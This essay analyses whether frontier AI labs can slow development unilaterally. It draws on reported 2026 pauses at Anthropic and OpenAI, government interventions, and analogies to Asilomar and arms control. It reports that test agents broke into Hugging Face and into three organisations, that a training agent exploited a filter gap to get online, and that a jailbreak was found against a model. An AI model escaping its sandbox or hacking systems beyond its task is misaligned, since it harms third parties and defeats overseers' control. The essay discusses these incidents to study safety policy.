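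A leading lab gives rivals outputs to distill, shows them which methods work, and makes it easier for them to raise money. Suppose a rival can match a new model four months after its release by learning from it, but would need ten months without it. If the leader stops before building that model, the world gets it six months later than the four-month gap suggests. But stopping also frees chips, researchers and customers for rivals, which could speed them up considerably if chips are as scarce as they were in 2026. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, so the claim that rivals would carry on at the same speed is a guess.

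The guess can also be self-fulfilling. In the stag hunt above, a lab that puts the chance of its rival being careful at 40% expects 1.2 from care and 1.4 from rushing, so it rushes. At 60%, it expects 1.8 from care and 1.6 from rushing, so it is careful. If both labs start at 40%, both rush, and each takes the other's behaviour as proof that it was right. Fudenberg and Koh's middle range works in a similar way. Leaders who say publicly that nobody else will stop therefore give their rivals a reason to expect rushing, and so to rush themselves. In a prisoner's dilemma, these expectations don't change the choice, because a lab gains by rushing even if it expects restraint.

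The last question is whether a lab is less to blame for building something that a competitor would have built anyway. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. Many people think that George may still refuse, because he is responsible for what he does and not only for how many weapons get made. If being replaceable were a complete excuse, four labs could build something disastrous together and each could be excused because the other three would have built it anyway. In its 2023 footnote, Anthropic rejected this excuse for its own models.

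Anthropic argued in 2026 that stopping alone could make things worse, which would be a reason to continue even for someone who takes full responsibility for their actions. This argument does not depend on stopping being futile, but it needs much stronger evidence than the futility claim does. Anthropic would have to do enough good at the frontier, through its research and example, to outweigh the risk from its own models and any acceleration it causes at other labs.

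### Whether AI is a race at all

Some critics think the word "race" already concedes too much to the case for rushing. The researcher Katja Grace argued in Time magazine in 2023 that AI is less like an arms race than a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by walking carefully, but anyone who sprints may break the ice under all of them. Whoever first builds a dangerous AI might win nothing, because it could escape their control. Grace therefore thinks a lab gains much less than people assume by rushing while others hold back.

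Talk of a race can itself undermine cooperation on responsible development, according to earlier work cited by Fernández Domingos and Han. Leaders who believe there is a finish line will also see a short delay as a possible defeat, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the first team to finish determines the outcome. If there is no finish line, a two-month delay means only two months of lost sales.

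But dropping the race metaphor would not remove commercial pressure, because labs compete for customers, chips and investment every month, whether or not anyone ever wins. On Dafoe's account of selection, a group can lose ground without believing it is in a race. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish line either, and its firms still race when the danger is low. Grace's argument is strongest against the belief that being first is worth almost any risk.

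### Whether good practice spreads

Anthropic has long argued that competition can also improve safety, in what it calls a race to the top. A lab adopts a good practice, customers and recruits come to expect it, and rivals follow. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. If this works, a careful lab at the frontier changes its rivals' behaviour, which is the sort of benefit it needs to justify continuing.

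In its assessment of the first two and a half years of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so. Some developers also added filters against biological weapons, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on such policies in writing their rules.

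The timing fits Anthropic's account, but imitation was not the only cause. Karnofsky had worked with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the idea, so some labs may have heard it from the same people. Governments also pushed for safety frameworks, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish them. These influences probably reinforced each other, and it is hard to say how much Anthropic's example added.

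The practices that spread also put labs at little competitive disadvantage. A lab can publish a policy or add a filter without falling behind the frontier, and it may gain customers. Anthropic found the cost of its own more demanding safeguards manageable, but concluded that those it had planned for more dangerous models might be impossible without collective action. Its promise to copy a rival's better safety measures is also limited by cost, since it covers only measures that would cost Anthropic about as much as they cost the rival, or less.

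A lab may not need to be in front to set an example. Rivals could copy a good filter from a company six months behind, as long as that company had enough customers and respected researchers for others to notice. That weakens the case for keeping up regardless of the consequences, though a lab far behind might have no access to the models whose dangers it wants to study.

Weaker rules can spread in the same way as stronger ones. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will cite Anthropic's decision as a reason to drop their own promises to pause, without adding the risk reports Anthropic introduced to compensate. They still came to view the new policy more favourably, partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would keep the old promise. A promise that rivals don't believe can't reassure them, so in a stag hunt dropping it may have done less harm than it seemed. A lab that wanted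 to change its rivals' expectations would have to hold back when they could see that doing so put it at a disadvantage.

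## What happened when labs slowed down in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both held back work several times in 2026 without any agreement that rivals would do the same. Each case tests the middle claim, that no lab can depart from the pipeline's course on its own and still stay solvent and keep building frontier models.

| Lab | What it held back | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public release of Mythos | February to June |
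| Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October |
| OpenAI | Rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September |
| Anthropic | Its next pretraining run | November to January, or later |
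| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Announced on 30 November, with no end date |

### Four months without Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, its strongest model at the time, and said it was too dangerous to release to the public. Amodei later wrote on X, as quoted by Tech Trenches, that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

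Selected organisations could still use Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, used it on more than 50 of its code repositories. *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026) reports that on 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. An unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. The hold ended in June, the same month US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models for about three weeks.

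Anthropic kept selling its other models during the hold, and its revenue rose by 145% in the second quarter, even though Mythos was off the market for most of it. Some of the sales it gave up may also have been small, since few customers later chose the expensive Fable 5 over cheaper versions of Claude.

The lost lead is harder to check, because only Anthropic knows how far ahead it was. Amodei's "several-month" estimate is at least plausible. On 7 August, about six months after Anthropic began holding Mythos back, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. The comparison is rough because the two companies measure these abilities differently.

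Anthropic kept its top model from the public for months, the longest case of restraint in 2026. The case is the best evidence that a lab can do this and survive, but it is weaker evidence about slowing development, because Anthropic had already finished the model and kept training others.

### OpenAI stops twice

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI immediately stopped the jobs in its research clusters that let its models run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then restored the jobs one at a time as it secured them.

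On 18 August, OpenAI announced further measures in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while staff attacked its research systems to find weak points and extended its monitoring. The company cited the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as its reasons. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, with no end date, and so were many other jobs involving Astra. Smaller training runs continued, and safety research had priority in moving to the more secure systems.

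OpenAI wrote that this had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It gave one figure, for its new monitoring system, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. A model running on 1,000 chips would need roughly another 200 for monitoring. That expense continues after a pause ends, and OpenAI said it would not pass the expense on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

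Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down, but two weeks later it revealed that it had. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that, after finding that Claude had broken into three organisations during tests, the company stopped external hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks. Most of this work had resumed by 1 September. The two companies may well have been holding back at the same time, without the public knowing about Anthropic's pause. In Fortune's (2026) view, they were now competing to look more attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left.

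OpenAI's second pause followed an incident on 20 September. An agent in training had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. When its search tool returned nothing useful, it found a gap in the filter that blocked outside addresses and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's safety argument for the run depended on the model being unable to get online. The company stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had closed the gap and tested the system again, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. OpenAI ended the pause on 1 October, so the wider stoppage lasted 11 days at most.

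Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 during those days, on 22 September. It must have trained the model well before OpenAI's incident, so it wasn't exploiting the pause, but it didn't wait for OpenAI either. On 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. About a month later, thezvi judged Anthropic's models clearly the best available and was waiting for GPT-6.2 to see whether OpenAI could catch up.

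OpenAI arguably had no choice but to pause. When a company's software breaks into other people's computers, its managers have strong reasons to stop and look for the fault, even if they care only about lawsuits and their own security. The pauses are therefore poor evidence of how freely leaders can act when they change their minds, but better evidence of what a lab can afford, because lost research time costs the same whatever the reason for it. OpenAI kept selling its existing models throughout, and its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in October.

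OpenAI also did more than the incident required. It permanently abandoned the training run in which the agent had got online, even though the reward system was already correctly penalising that behaviour and OpenAI could have fixed the filter and resumed.

### Anthropic postpones a training run

Of the 2026 slowdowns, the one Amodei announced on 30 November looks most like a free choice. He wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January", mainly to protect the weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph in which he said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will wait longer if its safety work isn't good enough by January.

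Separately, Anthropic stopped general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, the programs that detect attempts to misuse a model. This hold has no fixed length. Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further. The six-week delay applies only to a training run that hadn't begun. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) conflates that delay with the hold on releases and describes a six-week delay to a public release.

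Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that "advances the frontier". During the wait, its researchers may use the model for safety research but not to make future models more capable. Older models are exempt. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away.

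Slowing down also uses staff who could be building models. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so 100 people is roughly 2% of the company, but probably a much larger share of those who build its models.

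A rough calculation suggests that the six weeks themselves will not cost Anthropic much money. Its sales were running at about $81 billion a year in October, or $1.6 billion a week. If the delayed model would have raised sales by a fifth from its first day, launching it six weeks late would cost about $1.9 billion, less than 1% of the roughly $252 billion the company had available. The fifth is a guess, but even if the model would have doubled sales, the delay would cost less than $10 billion.

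The delay could even bring in money in the short run, since Anthropic could sell waiting customers some of the capacity it would have used for pretraining. How much it could sell depends partly on the new, more secure computer systems it is setting up for the run.

Competitors did not stop. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, and Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a proposed global pact to keep humans in control. As VandeHei and Allen (2026) describe them in *AI leaders beg*, neither statement included a matching delay. A few days is too short a period to support much of a conclusion. OpenAI had also lost several weeks that autumn, which a commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought was about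 as much time as Anthropic was giving up. If so, Anthropic slowed down alone only nominally, because its closest rival had already lost a similar amount of time, and the case is a less demanding test of slowing down alone than it looks.

### The share price on 30 November

Anthropic's shares rose by $14.57, or 15.9%, on the day of the announcement and closed at $106.45, according to the Associated Press story carried by WPXI. The rise doesn't show that investors reward restraint, because many funds had to buy the shares that day whatever Amodei wrote. Funds that track an index have to hold the companies in it, and MSCI, which compiles share indexes, had announced that it would add Anthropic to its main global indexes as of the close on 30 November, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*.

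Berenberg, a bank, estimated that purchases by funds tracking the indexes could exceed $19 billion in Anthropic's first month (Wang, 2026, *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indices*). Only part of that buying would fall on 30 November. The shares were up about 7% when the market opened, and more than half of the day's rise came later. That timing is consistent with index funds buying near the close, but also with investors taking a few hours to read a long essay and reacting well to it.

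On the same day, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind the latest encryption standards. Some investors may have bought because of what the models could do.

Anthropic had already disclosed the delay itself in its prospectus of 26 October, which said it was putting off pretraining for more than a month to protect its weights. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reported this at the time. Anyone who bought the shares when they first traded on 19 November could have known about it.

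A rise of this size was also not unusual for this stock. It touched $73.85 on 25 November and had recovered by about 24% by the last close before the essay appeared. On 3 December it rose another 8.3%, to $121.04, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026).

The share price rules out a panic, because if investors had thought the delay would ruin the company, enough of them would probably have sold to outweigh the index funds' buying. The price can't show that they approved of the delay, or how they would react to a longer one. Isolating the essay's effect would require at least a similar announcement on a day without forced buying or other large news, and a comparison with how other AI shares moved.

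### Can outsiders check a delay?

The strongest objection to counting the November case as restraint is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so outsiders can't tell a deliberate delay from a normal gap between two pretraining runs. Tech Trenches points out that the company's own documents are the only evidence for the planned and new dates, and that Anthropic alone will decide when its safety work is good enough to start. A commenter on LessWrong, the forum where StanislavKrym posted, suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and be moving on to post-training as usual.

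The company's claim has some support. Tech Trenches, a harsh critic, accepts that something was postponed, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences. Another LessWrong commenter thought that staff would expose such a public lie. But a lab can exaggerate a delay without lying. Large training runs slip for many reasons, including late chips and unfinished software, and managers can sincerely attribute delays to safety that would have happened anyway.

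Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a lab, could check both the schedule and the 14-day wait if they had records of when staff planned to start a run and which jobs later used the new model. Anthropic has brought in people from METR, SecureBio and Accenture for similar purposes. But according to thezvi, the labs have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in the autumn, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. For the 14-day wait, Amodei doesn't say in his essay that anyone will check or publish which research used the model, and Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research.

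OpenAI's pauses are a little easier to believe because the company admitted embarrassing failures along with them, but outsiders still can't tell how much of its training stopped. Labs may also slow down without announcing it. Anthropic's summer pause became public only afterwards.

### How much is six weeks?

Critics also object that Anthropic kept releasing products on time. It released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei first called for a slowdown, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The gap between those releases was seven weeks, longer than the minimum delay to the pretraining run. Tech Trenches also notes that Anthropic's warnings have often come close to product launches or fundraising rounds, though it admits it can't prove anyone planned this.

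Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American labs are seldom more than a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese labs by more than six months to a year. If "a few months" means three, the leading lab could be delayed twice like this before its nearest rival caught up. It could be delayed four to eight times before Chinese labs did. This assumes that each delay sets the lab back a full six weeks and that nobody else slows down.

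The six-week delay probably sets progress back by less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used his group's computer model of AI progress to estimate how much later dangerous abilities would arrive because of it. The median estimate was two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving methods and doing post-training while the pretraining run waits, so most progress continues.

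His group expects a larger effect from the 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps to it for every new model. In their simulations, the wait delays the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

A hypothetical example shows how delays from such a rule can add up. Suppose each new model lets researchers work 1.25 times as fast as the previous one did. During a 14-day wait, they do 14 days' work at the old pace instead of 17.5, and they need 2.8 days at the new pace to make up the difference. Over five models in a row, they lose 14 days. The rule matters more as models contribute more to research. Claude already leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, according to the company's own index, up from less than 1% in February.

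Amodei is measuring Anthropic's place among its competitors, while Lifland is measuring how much time the world gains. A lab could launch its next product six weeks late and still be only days behind in research. If Lifland is right, however, Anthropic also gave up fairly little by delaying in November, which makes the delay weaker evidence about whether a lab could withstand a larger sacrifice.

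### From weeks to years

Anthropic went slightly further than it had indicated in its prospectus. As thezvi reads the prospectus, the company told investors that it would bring in embedded evaluators by itself, but that slowing frontier development had to happen across the industry. Yet Anthropic disclosed in the same filing that it was delaying a training run on its own, and five weeks later it adopted the 14-day wait unilaterally.

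Anthropic will voluntarily wait two weeks before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, which only slightly slows its plan to use AI to build better AI. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Earlier in the year, the company had withdrawn its promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell short, so that decision would also rest with its leaders.

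The middle claim is therefore false for pauses lasting weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped important work without an agreement, stayed in business and kept building frontier models. The Mythos case extends this to about four months, but only for withholding one model while selling others. Nobody can verify the November delay, but the other cases are enough to refute the claim without it.

The effects of these slowdowns can't simply be scaled up to predict those of a slowdown lasting a year or more. The labs kept nearly all their customers supplied, so they never found out how many would leave a company with nothing new to sell. Their chips stayed useful and their growth continued. If Anthropic's growth stopped for good, its money would run out around 2030. A long delay would also give rivals time to hire away its researchers, who might not want to spend years at a lab that had fallen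 behind.

Lifland thinks it would take many years of slower development to make the risks very small, far longer than any lead an American lab has over China. He therefore wants an international agreement, and wants the United States to pause first to show that it is serious. If he is right about the time needed, labs could tolerate the delays of 2026 mainly because they were too short to reduce the risks that far. If much less time would be enough, several delays like these might be useful, and a lab could probably tolerate them.

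January may be a harder test. If Anthropic decides its safeguards are still inadequate and postpones the run until the summer, while Google and OpenAI release new generations of models, its leaders will have to accept visibly falling behind to keep their word.

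## What governments and labs can do together

A government can give the same order to every lab within its reach, and to the companies that supply them. If a law made Google and OpenAI wait too, Anthropic could postpone its January run without falling behind them. So even if no single lab can change the pipeline's course alone, that does not prove the strong claim, that labs and governments together can't change it either.

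### One letter from the Commerce Department

On 12 June 2026, the US Department of Commerce used export control law to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the department did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying. It presumably had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

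The affair began at Amazon, which is both a supplier and a rival of Anthropic. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), an Amazon researcher found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that might let attackers use Fable 5. Amazon's chief executive told officials about it. There is no sign that he did so to hurt a rival. Anthropic replied that the same weakness affected models that had been on sale for months.

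Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, let some trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again from late June, then lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious use, and work with it on how to release future models. Under pressure from the same officials, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to customers the officials had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's hope that this would not become "the long-term default".

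One government took two leading models off the market within hours and gained a say in later releases. This refutes the strong claim as it applies to releasing closed models, at least for a few weeks. It is much weaker evidence about development, because Anthropic could still train new models and sell its older ones.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Reddie notes that export controls regulate things that cross a border, but the models' weights stay in the United States and foreigners use them over the internet. President Trump's June executive order provides only for voluntary reviews of frontier models, and Just Security argues that compulsory licensing would need either an existing legal power or a new law. The administration reportedly finished its review framework in August but kept it secret. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing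 System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only", and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes the June intervention as "arbitrary". Officials can stop a release this way, but labs can't plan their precautions around rules they haven't seen.

The European Commission has clearer powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the European Union and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. At Anthropic's October rate of sales, the largest possible fine would be about $2.4 billion, less than two weeks of the compute payments the company owes over the coming year. A lab might accept that as a business expense, so losing the European market is probably the greater threat. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned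 to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps that month, over agents that had hacked other companies during tests. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such tests.

### Why scarce chips give states a lever

The scarcity that limits labs also makes them easier to regulate. Few factories make AI processors and fast memory, so a state with influence over those factories can limit every lab without knowing what each one is planning. Officials can also count chips, and the data centers that house them use a great deal of electricity. Most of the leading chip designers are American, and US export law also covers many chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

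So far the United States has used its control over AI chips to hold back other countries rather than its own labs. It restricts chip sales to China and Russia. The Biden administration planned to limit exports to many more countries, but Trump's Commerce Department withdrew the rule in May 2025, the week it was due to take effect. Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* quotes the department as saying the rule would have "stifled American innovation". A government that sees AI as a race is reluctant to use chip controls, its strongest means of slowing AI development.

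A limit on chips would also weaken with time. Suppose governments capped training runs at 100,000 chips, and better methods halved the number needed for a given result each year. After three years, a lab could match today's largest permitted run with 12,500 chips, which are much easier to hide. The limit would have given safety researchers a few years, which might be all they need.

### From a petition to a White House accord

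In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research deliberately, but they did not call for a slowdown itself. They said the effort was needed because every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

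The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. If they meant it, some of the industry's most senior people wanted a choice they felt they didn't have. That belief is also convenient for a lab's leader, because it excuses carrying on. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped the statement would create "common knowledge" that labs may need to coordinate. Common knowledge would help if the labs are in a stag hunt, but not if they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

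*OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in early September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Days later, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Labs would give outside evaluators the same access as employees; companies in democracies would agree, with government help, on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress; and the United States would seek an understanding with China. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can now learn a lot from studying current models.

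His rivals were unusually supportive. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also backed independent auditors, but wanted open models to thrive and did not want a handful of companies in control. Investors were less enthusiastic, and AI shares fell that week, according to Martin in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. He expected the market to push the labs away from restraint even if their leaders were sincere.

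On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign. The companies that signed promised four layers of oversight: controls on what their models can do, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor, and a board committee to which the team and auditor report. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* explains. The accord also does not establish a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

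A company could keep every promise in Trump's accord with large tech companies and still train as fast as before. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes Trump as saying at the ceremony that "whoever wins super intelligence wins". The accord may make labs safer, but it doesn't assure any lab that its rivals will wait.

### Waiting periods and thresholds

In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called for compulsory tests for models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, and for a government power to block their release, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. By 30 November he wanted regulators to be able to block training and internal use as well. Under the proposal described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, labs would have to assess a model's risks when they began training it or using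 it themselves, as well as before selling it. After finishing a much more capable model, a lab would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work.

The wait is meant to stop AI from speeding up its own development faster than people can follow. If each new model made research 1.25 times as fast, a 90-day wait would delay a lab by about 18 days per model, compared with less than three days under Anthropic's voluntary 14-day rule.

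Amodei also proposed capability thresholds, set by an expert agency, at which a lab would have to stop until its safeguards had improved enough. On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman make a similar call for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. OpenAI's first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common rules.

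OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, which is hard to fake and easy to compare. But a limit based on perplexity alone would not have captured most of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI says it would also use other evaluations, and it would have to rely on them heavily.

| Proposal | Waiting period | Capability threshold | Binding in early December? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July | None | None | No |
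| Amodei, September | None; limits on the rate of progress, without figures | None | No; Anthropic and OpenAI volunteered to admit evaluators |
| White House accord, September | None | None | No |
| Amodei, November | 60 to 90 days | Yes, at levels an agency would set | No |
| OpenAI, November | None | Yes, starting with monitoring | No |

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would go further and ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). But by 2 December, after eleven weeks of appeals, there were "no new laws, no real enforcement," as VandeHei and Allen put it. The binding rules were older ones, mainly export controls, European law and state laws, and none of them made a lab wait for its rivals. California's SB 53, for example, makes developers disclose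 their safety procedures and report serious incidents.

### Could the rules hold?

A waiting period works only if someone can check that labs are observing it. Amodei's model is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank. thezvi doubts that compulsory risk reports would restrain a lab that wanted to game them, and points out that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and a separate policy of its own. Evaluators inside the labs would help more if a regulator could act on their findings.

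Competition law is a more technical obstacle. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed to delay their next models by six months, their customers would have less choice and might pay more. Courts usually treat agreements between competitors to restrict supply as illegal, even when the motives are good. Amodei therefore asked for government support and an exemption, while Altman replied that labs needn't wait for one. Each is partly right, because a lab can admit evaluators or publish its own thresholds without any agreement with a rival, but a shared timetable for delays is much riskier. A law that imposed the same delay on every lab would remove the problem, because the labs would no longer need to agree on one among themselves.

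The most common objection is competition from China. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September, "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause." RANE warned that American limits on releases could hand Chinese companies a victory. Open weights make this more pressing, because if a Chinese lab publishes a model during an American delay, neither government can control that model afterward.

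Amodei replies that the United States can go more slowly if it keeps advanced chips from China and stops Chinese companies from renting them in foreign data centres. thezvi agrees, and thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does. Their argument is plausible for delays of a few months. For longer delays, restricting chips may conflict with slowing down, because China's leaders have little reason to join an agreement on pace with a country that is trying to keep them behind. The two countries have had some contact, and Amodei welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though a hotline would not by itself limit AI development.

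Bessent's prediction could be self-fulfilling, and no American government has tested it by offering China a joint slowdown. Governments have shown that they can stop a release, and they could probably slow the largest training runs for several years by restricting chips. If they never use these powers, AI will develop as if the strong claim were true. Dafoe would say that competition between states makes governments reluctant to act, just as competition between labs makes labs reluctant. But a state can negotiate treaties and bind its companies to them, which no lab can do, so the pressure on governments is easier to remove.

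### Who gains from the rules

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to suit themselves. VandeHei and Allen report his argument that tests and audits are fixed costs that "big labs can absorb", while businesses that make small custom models can't. Fixed costs do fall harder on small companies. A rule that cost $50 million a year to follow would take about 0.06% of Anthropic's sales at the October rate, but it would bankrupt most start-ups.

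Amodei's answer is to apply the law only to frontier companies, which protects the small businesses in Sacks's example as long as lawmakers don't widen the definition later. A newcomer to the frontier would still have to comply, but it would already need billions of dollars for chips, so the rules would add little to the cost of entry. A capability threshold would also stop the leading lab first, while its rivals could continue until they reached the same level, so a leader that only wanted to protect its lead would be unlikely to ask for one. But exempting small developers creates a gap, because safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and alter.

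Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives encourage a race to the bottom and denies that anything about AI's future is inevitable. But he doesn't think the industry should police itself, least of all under the guidance of the company that is winning. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, adds that technology companies have often called for regulation in public while paying lobbyists to oppose it. These are good reasons to judge the labs by the bills they support and to have someone else write the thresholds, but they don't imply that thresholds would fail.

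### Gene splicing and missiles

People have restrained promising or powerful technologies before. In July 1974, biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous bacteria. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. The following February, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into rules for the research it funded. It later relaxed many of them as the experiments proved safer than people had feared.

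AI shares some of these conditions. The experts raised the alarm themselves, a small number of laboratories led the field, and the proposed thresholds resemble Asilomar's graded precautions. But the biologists had no data centres to pay for and few investors to answer to, so waiting several months mostly delayed their publications. Many also depended on public grants, which gave officials an easy way to enforce the rules, whereas frontier labs depend on private funders who want growth. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists will hold back together when they lose little by waiting.

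The United States and the Soviet Union had a much stronger rivalry when they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987. They agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had eliminated 2,692. Neither had to trust the other, because inspectors watched missiles being destroyed and each country stationed staff outside one of the other's missile factories to check what came out. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it.

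Controlling chips resembles Cold War arms control fairly closely. Two states again have most of the power, both could suffer from a disaster, and inspectors could count chips leaving a factory or check a data centre. Models are harder to control than missiles, because anyone with access to the weights can copy them in secret. A country that secretly went on training might also gain a decisive advantage, whereas hiding a few missiles would have gained it little, since both sides kept thousands of other nuclear weapons. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks that slowing AI could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War treaties.

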